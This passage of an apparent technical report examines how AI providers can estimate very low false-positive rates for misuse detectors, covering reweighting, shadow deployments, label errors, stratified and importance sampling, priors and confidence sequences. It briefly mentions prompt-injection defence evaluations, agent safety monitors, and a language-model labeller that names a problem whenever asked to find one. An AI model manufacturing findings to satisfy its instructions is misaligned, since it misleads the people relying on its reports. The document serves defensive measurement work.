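As a compromise, the selected probe averages scores within ten-token windows and takes the highest average, which reduces the effect of a single stray token. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. A provider could also set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. If token scores have an exponential tail with scale σ, keeping the FPR constant as the number of independent tokens grows 900-fold requires raising the threshold by σ ln 900, or about 6.8σ. The provider would then miss more long attacks.

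Prompts near a million tokens are rare, but if they made up even 0.1% of benign traffic, an FPR of 7.76% on them would add 0.0078 percentage points to the overall rate, more than three quarters of a 0.01% allowance. Ordinary prompts are also getting longer. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 by late 2025, and programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000, according to *State of AI* (2026). If tokens are independent, the formula makes a small FPR proportional to average prompt length, so that growth alone would quadruple it.

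### Reweighting old data to a new mix

When only the mix of request categories has changed, a provider can correct an old estimate without labelling a new sample. The provider weights each old request in category *i* by *r*ᵢ = *w*′ᵢ/*w*ᵢ, the category's new share divided by its old one. The estimated FPR is the total weight of the flagged requests divided by *n*, the size of the old sample. On average, this equals Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ*f*ᵢ = Σ *w*′ᵢ*f*ᵢ, the FPR for the new mix, where *f*ᵢ is the FPR within category *i*.

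Suppose an old sample of a million benign requests has 100 flags, split as in the three-category example into 50 on toxicology, 40 on violent fiction and 10 on everything else. If toxicology's share of traffic triples, its 50 flags each get a weight of 3 and the others keep a weight of almost exactly 1. The weighted total is about 200, so the estimated false-positive rate for the new traffic is 0.020%.

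The estimate is less precise than one from 100 equally weighted flags, because half of the flags now carry most of the weight. A standard formula for the effective number of equally weighted observations is (Σ*r*)²/Σ*r*². Here it gives 200²/500, or 80, which means a relative standard error of about 11%. A million new requests would contain about 200 flags, so the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 400,000 new requests.

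Applying the formula to all requests, flagged or not, would hide this loss, because toxicology is so rare that tripling its weight lowers the effective sample size of the whole set by less than 0.1%. For a very low FPR, the provider should apply the formula only to the flagged requests.

The weights are uncertain. If the provider finds 30 toxicology questions among 100,000 new benign requests, its estimate of the new share has a relative standard error of 18%, which carries over to toxicology's contribution to the corrected FPR. Sorting errors can distort the weights more. Suppose the program that sorts requests into categories mislabels 0.1% of everyday requests as toxicology. When real toxicology questions triple, their apparent share then rises only from 0.11% to 0.13%. The weight is about 1.2 instead of 3, and the corrected FPR is 0.011% instead of 0.020%.

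*VX-One* describes reweighting with estimated weights as "mitigation, not guarantee". Its system gives a set of possible answers for each case. In tests, reweighting changed how often that set included the right answer by up to 2.2 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The system kept every weight between 0.1 and 10. Such limits stop a few requests from dominating the estimate, but they bias it if a category has grown more than tenfold.

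Reweighting also depends on each category's FPR staying the same, so it can't correct a score shift. It can't estimate how often the detector flags a kind of request that is missing from the old sample, such as toxicology questions. If the provider leaves that category out, it assumes that the category's FPR matches the average of the rest. Without evidence about those requests, the provider knows only that their contribution to the overall FPR is between zero and their share of benign traffic. A new kind of request that makes up 0.01% of benign traffic could therefore use up the whole allowance if the detector flagged all of it.

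## How can live traffic and targeted sampling replace a huge labelled set?

A provider can measure an FPR of about 0.006% to within roughly a fifth by running a detector on 2 million live requests and labelling only the 200 it flags. The other requests need no labels, because an unflagged request can't be a false positive. A provider that can't score that much traffic can instead label more of the kinds of request that cause false flags. In the three-category example, 30,000 labels chosen this way give as precise an estimate as about 270,000 random ones.

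### Labelling only the flags

A shadow deployment provides large numbers of requests with little effort, since scoring is automatic. It also does not alter the traffic. If the detector blocked requests, some users would rephrase and try again, adding requests similar to those already flagged.

With *p* again the harmful share of requests and *d* the detection rate, the flag rate is

*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

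The FPR, *f*, is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the fraction of requests that are harmful. When one request in 10,000 is harmful, the FPR can exceed the flag rate by at most a ten-thousandth of its own value. The flag rate is therefore a practical upper bound on the FPR, and measuring it requires no labels.

Labelling the flagged requests turns the ceiling on the FPR into an estimate. Suppose the detector flags 200 of 2 million requests, a flag rate of 0.01%, and reviewers judge 80 of the flagged requests to be harmful. The other 120 are false positives, so the FPR is about 0.006%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of roughly 0.005% to 0.007%. The exact number of benign requests is unknown because the detector misses some harmful ones, but even 2,000 missed requests would change the estimate by only a thousandth of its value.

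Reviewers needn't read every flag. If they read a random 50 of the 200 and find the same proportions, the relative standard error rises from 9% to about 14%. Repeated flags from the same person are a bigger concern. If the 120 false flags came from 40 users with three each, they would provide only about as much information as 40 independent flags, and the interval would widen to about 0.004% to 0.008%.

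Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05%, so the FPR could have been below 0.01% only if more than four fifths of the flags were correct.

Counting flags directly also avoids the noise of subtracting one refusal rate from another. If Sharma and colleagues had counted their classifiers' own flags in the 5,000 conversations and found 19, the 95% interval would have been 0.23% to 0.59%.

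Comparing two versions of a detector takes even fewer labels. If both versions score the same traffic, requests that both flag don't affect the difference between their false-positive rates. Suppose the old version flags 200 requests, the new one flags 190, and they have 150 in common. Reviewers need to label only the 90 that one version flagged and the other passed. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) develops this idea for model updates in general. In its tests, when an update only stored fine-tuned weights at lower precision, it took a median of 24 labels to confirm that performance had not become unacceptably worse.

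### When the labels are wrong

Even if only one request in 20,000 in a benign set is actually harmful, which is clean enough for most purposes, the error can nearly double a very low apparent FPR. With a detector that catches 90% of harmful requests, these mislabelled requests add 0.0045 percentage points, so a true rate of 0.005% appears as 0.0095%.

Contamination also raises the threshold. With the bell curves used earlier, a threshold at the fifth-highest of 100,000 benign scores catches about 87% of harmful requests. If the set contains five harmful requests, they will probably take several of the top places, and the resulting higher threshold catches only about 77%.

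The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from an AI security team at Ant Group, gives false-positive rates in this range. Across five sets of mathematics, coding, science and general prompts, its probe flagged an average of 0.01% of one language model's responses and 0.04% of another's. The report cautions that the sets have not had an exhaustive safety audit and may contain a few unsafe requests or responses. Each set counts equally in the average, so one flag in a set of 1,000 prompts would raise the average by 0.02 percentage points.

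Some apparent false positives turn out to be correct detections when people review them. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that a record labelled benign was a request to build software for hijacking a vehicle's controls. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests language models that check answers against source documents, reviewed 25 apparent false positives and found that none were false alarms. In 22 cases, the model had caught a real error other than the one the label recorded.

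Reviewers make mistakes too. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automated evaluator disagreed with the first human label on 84 responses, and reviewers then relabelled those responses without seeing either verdict. They overturned 2 of 10 apparent false positives and 16 of 74 apparent misses. Relabelling only the disagreements corrects some mistakes, but it can only lower the measured error rates, because it never revisits cases where the evaluator and the first reviewer were both wrong.

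Treating every flagged request as "probably harmful" and deleting it from the benign set is much worse, because the measured FPR is then zero however bad the detector is. Cleaning the set with a different classifier causes a milder form of the same bias. If that classifier also flags 80% of the detector's false positives, deleting everything it flags would lower the measured FPR from 0.006% to 0.0012%.

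Some flagged requests are not clearly benign or harmful. Suppose two reviewers agree that 105 of the 200 flags are benign and 65 are harmful, but disagree about 30. The FPR is then between 0.0053% and 0.0068%, a range about two thirds as wide as the sampling interval. Publishing both ends is more informative than settling the 30 cases by a rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which labels changes to security detection rules, leaves undecidable cases out of its estimates but reports how often they occur.

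### Why errors matter less among flags

Label errors do the most damage when the thing being counted is rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies, using a language model as the labeller. If *h* is the true harmful share, *s* the share of harmful items labelled harmful, and *e* the share of harmless items labelled harmful, then

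measured share = *sh* + *e*(1 − *h*).

When *h* and *e* are both 0.1%, about half of the items labelled harmful are harmless.

Harmful requests are common among the flags, so the same errors have little effect there. In the shadow deployment, *h* is 40%. If reviewers mislabel 10% of harmful flags and 10% of benign ones, they will report about 84 harmful and 116 benign requests, compared with the true 80 and 120. The estimated FPR is 0.0058% instead of 0.006%. A provider that knows *s* and *e* can solve the equation for the true share:

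*h* = (measured share − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

The provider should measure *s* and *e* on flagged requests, because these are harder to label than ordinary ones. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues use the same sampling design to draw their validation items as they use for the main estimate.

Instructions can bias a language model used as a labeller. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however minor. A labeller instructed that way would label benign flagged conversations as harmful and make the FPR look too low. Anthropic recommends offering an explicit "nothing notable" answer.

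*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks a monitor's alarms so that human reviewers can prioritise them. This helps reviewers find false alarms sooner, but the first alarms they read will include a higher proportion of false ones than the full set does. Reviewing a random sample of alarms avoids this bias.

### What the provider is allowed to read

Privacy rules often make flagged requests easier to review than other traffic. For its most capable models, Anthropic retains prompts and outputs temporarily, but staff can read them only through a controlled access path, for example after an automated flag. Under such a rule, reviewers can check flags but can't easily read a random sample of unflagged requests. The provider can therefore measure the FPR more easily than the share of misuse the detector misses.

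Anthropic keeps chats flagged for policy violations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. After the text is deleted, the company can still count old flags, but it can't relabel those chats under a revised policy.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is for business customers whose data the company does not retain. It sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or responses, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers investigate alerts themselves and may hand over material to appeal a decision, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains. If the signals include every flag, OpenAI could calculate a flag rate for this traffic, but it would need customers' cooperation to estimate the false-positive rate.

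Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. The overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans but 11% of appeals. The true share of mistaken bans could be between these figures or outside them, and we can't tell which without knowing how people who appeal differ from those who don't. The figures also cover decisions about accounts, not single requests.

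Automated summaries protect privacy but can hide rare categories. Anthropic Insights, a tool that has Claude read conversations and group them by subject, drops any group below a minimum size. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a subject that makes up 0.01% of traffic would appear about 25 times, and the summary might omit it if those conversations were split across several groups. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum sizes substantially.

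### Sampling the categories that matter

Sometimes a provider can't score millions of requests, perhaps because the detector is a large language model or hasn't been deployed yet. It can then divide benign traffic into categories, or strata, and sample each one separately. Suppose it tests *n*ᵢ requests from category *i*, finds *k*ᵢ false flags, and knows the category share *w*ᵢ. The stratified estimate of the FPR is

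Σ *w*ᵢ*k*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ.

On average, *k*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ equals the category's true rate *f*ᵢ, so the estimate equals Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, the overall FPR. The variance of *k*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ is *f*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ. Multiplying a quantity by *w*ᵢ multiplies its variance by *w*ᵢ², and the variances of independent samples add, so the variance of the estimate is

Σ *w*ᵢ²*f*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ.

The table applies this to the earlier example, where violent fiction and toxicology make up 0.03% of benign traffic and cause nine tenths of the false flags. Each row uses 30,000 labels, and the true FPR is 0.010%.

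| Fiction | Toxicology | Everything else | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Random sample | Random sample | 0.0058 |
| 6 | 3 | 29,991 | 0.0047 |
| 100 | 100 | 29,800 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 28,000 | 0.0019 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0032 |

A random sample would need about 270,000 requests to match the standard error of 0.0019. Fixing the number of requests from each category in proportion to its traffic, as in the second row, helps only a little. Most of the gain comes from oversampling the two rare categories, and 100 requests from each are enough to achieve most of that gain.

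The best allocation makes *n*ᵢ proportional to *w*ᵢ√(*f*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ)). Here that gives 729 fiction requests, 456 toxicology questions and 28,815 others, and the standard error is still 0.0019 to two significant figures. The formula requires the rates that the provider is trying to measure, so Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally impractical for monitoring and allocate labels in proportion to traffic. But with categories this rare, proportional allocation loses most of the benefit. A small pilot or a rough guess at the rates is enough to choose the allocation, since the standard error changes little near the best one.

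A smaller standard error doesn't reduce the evidence needed for a strict ceiling by the same factor. If the false-positive rate on everything else is 0.001%, the detector will most likely flag none of 28,000 such requests. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.011%. Adding the 0.009 percentage points from the rare categories gives an upper bound of about 0.020%. A random sample of 30,000 with three flags gives a one-sided upper bound of about 0.026%, so the improvement is modest. Showing that everything else contributes less than 0.001 percentage points would take about 300,000 requests with no flags.

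### Errors in the category shares

Stratified sampling needs accurate category shares and a reliable way to find members of each category. If toxicology is really 0.02% of benign traffic but the provider uses 0.01%, the estimated false-positive rate is 0.005 percentage points too low, which is more than twice the standard error. Labelling more toxicology questions won't correct an error in the category's share.

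Estimating the shares from 100,000 automatically sorted requests also adds a standard error of about 0.0018 points, nearly as much as the error from all the labels combined. With a million sorted requests, this falls to about 0.0006 points.

The safest approach is to define each category by the output of the sorting program. "Toxicology" then means whatever the program puts in that group, and the provider can measure its share by running the program on all traffic. Sorting mistakes no longer bias the estimate, though they make it less precise. If the program puts 30% of real toxicology questions in "everything else", the standard error rises from 0.0019 to about 0.0030. The estimate can still be biased if the provider takes its test questions from a textbook instead of from the requests the program sorted.

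### Sampling by a cheaper score

A provider can also choose requests by a cheap score that predicts where the expensive detector will make mistakes. Importance sampling draws request *x* with probability *q*(*x*), which is higher for suspicious requests than their share of benign traffic, *p*(*x*). It then corrects for the extra sampling by giving each result a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

estimated FPR = (1/*n*) Σ *z*(*x*)*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

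where *z*(*x*) is 1 for a false positive and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as every request that could be a false positive has some chance of selection.

Suppose a provider uses a probe to choose 30,000 benign requests for testing a large classifier, taking half from the 1% with the highest probe scores and half from the rest. If the top 1% contains 95% of the classifier's false positives, the standard error is 0.0020 percentage points. If it contains only half of them, the standard error is 0.0058 percentage points, no better than random sampling. The error is larger because each false positive sampled from the lower 99% counts as much as 99 from the top group and adds 0.0066 percentage points to the estimate.

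At Pinterest, sampling by risk score raised the proportion of violating items in the sample by factors of 6 to 11 across three policy areas. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. When the scores became less accurate, the estimates stayed nearly unbiased, but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

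Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine stratified and importance sampling by using importance sampling within each stratum. On a proprietary Amazon data set with a 0.44% error rate, 500 labels chosen this way were 6.3 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 4.2 times for importance sampling alone. The combination was not always better, and on one small medical data set importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling. All the error rates they tested were at least 44 times the 0.01% target.

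Larger gains are possible when errors are very concentrated. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied language models' mistakes on mathematics problems generated from templates. For one template, one value of one fraction appeared in about 82% of a model's failures. By learning which values led to failures and sampling them more often, the team reduced the number of model runs needed by a factor of up to 156. They mixed in ordinary random sampling to keep the weights from becoming extreme. But they knew each problem's correct answer and exact probability, neither of which is available for live requests. They also reported only the combinations of model and template that produced enough failures to measure.

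### Synthetic benign prompts

A language model can quickly write thousands of harmless toxicology questions. These prompts help find failures, as Schwarz's model-written pairs showed.

Synthetic prompts are a weak basis for estimating overall FPR, because the generator and its instructions determine how common each kind of request is. If a detector flags none of a million independent synthetic prompts, its FPR on that generator's output is below 0.0003%. Its FPR on real users' prompts could be far higher, especially if the detector's training prompts came from the same generator.

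More efficient sampling doesn't solve this problem. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the chance of a rare output by repeatedly shifting sampling towards partial outputs that seem likely to lead to it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs with a tenth as many samples. Both methods can draw new samples from the model whose behaviour they measure. Applied to a prompt generator, they would precisely estimate the false-positive rate on the generator's prompts, not on real traffic.

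Synthetic prompts can still be used to estimate a category's missing false-positive rate in a stratified estimate, with the category's share taken from real traffic. If the detector flags 30% of synthetic toxicology questions but 50% of real ones, the overall false-positive estimate will be 0.008% instead of 0.010%. Testing 100 real toxicology questions would be enough to reveal the difference in flag rates.

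### How much a prior adds

Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each false-positive rate was before the data were collected. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*) and the detector flags *k* of *n* benign requests, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The prior has roughly the same effect as having already observed *a* flags in *a* + *b* benign requests.

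After a clean sample, this choice can decide the answer. The table shows results for no flags in 10,000 requests, with one-sided limits.

| Prior | Average estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 0.010% | 0.030% |
| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | 0.005% | 0.019% |
| Beta(3, 30,000), from an earlier version's record | 0.0075% | 0.016% |
| Beta(1, 20,000), an optimistic expert | 0.0033% | 0.010% |

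The 10,000 clean requests appear to establish a rate below 0.01% only because the expert's prior adds the equivalent of 20,000 more that nobody tested. Before seeing any data, the expert already gave an 86% probability to a rate below 0.01%.

An earlier version's record is better evidence if the new version behaves similarly on the same traffic. A provider can give the old requests less weight to allow for differences, but must then judge how much less. With 30 flags in 300,000 requests, the choice of prior matters much less. The expert's prior gives an average estimate of 0.0097%, and the uniform prior gives 0.0103%.

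### Checking the rate every day

Ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a single look at the data, at a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose a provider checks after about 30,000, 47,000, 63,000 and 78,000 benign requests, and stops as soon as the usual 95% upper bound falls below 0.01%. A detector with an FPR of exactly 0.01% then passes about 11% of the time instead of 5%. More checks would further increase the chance of wrongly passing it.

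*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* explains that the chance of at least one false alarm still grows over time when only recent data is used, because the interval for each sliding window is valid only for that window.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. The provider can check it after every request and stop whenever it likes. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

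The formula matters a lot for rare events. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version that spreads a total error probability δ over time, allowing 6δ/(π²*n*²) at sample size *n*. The margin is √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2*n*)), where δₙ is that allowance. With δ at 5%, the margin after 2 million requests is still 0.29 percentage points, or 29 times the target. This version ignores the low variance of rare events.

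A better version uses the binomial likelihood. Before seeing any data, the provider chooses a distribution *g* over possible rates. After *k* false flags in *n* benign requests, it keeps every rate *f* for which

∫ *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*g*(*q*) d*q* / [*f*ᵏ(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ] < 1/δ.

If *f* is the true rate, this ratio starts at 1 and on average neither rises nor falls. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ.

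With the optimistic Beta(1, 20,000) as *g*, the upper limit falls below 0.01% after about 41,000 clean requests, compared with 29,956 for a single planned test. For 120 false flags in 2 million requests, the interval is 0.0044% to 0.0080%, about two thirds wider than the ordinary one. A poor choice of *g* widens the intervals but doesn't break the 95% guarantee, whereas a poor Bayesian prior can make the stated limit wrong.

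Some newer methods let reviewers choose what to label as they go. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives confidence sequences that stay valid when the decision to request a human audit depends on an easily computed score and earlier results. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the guarantee to thresholds that a provider updates as its calibration set grows.

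The binomial sequence assumes the FPR stays constant. If the rate doubles after the first 2 million requests, the next 200,000 contain about 24 false flags instead of 12, but the overall estimate rises only from 0.0060% to 0.0065%. Starting a new sequence each month reveals such changes sooner. To keep the total risk at 5% over a year, the provider would have to divide that 5% among twelve sequences, which makes each interval wider.
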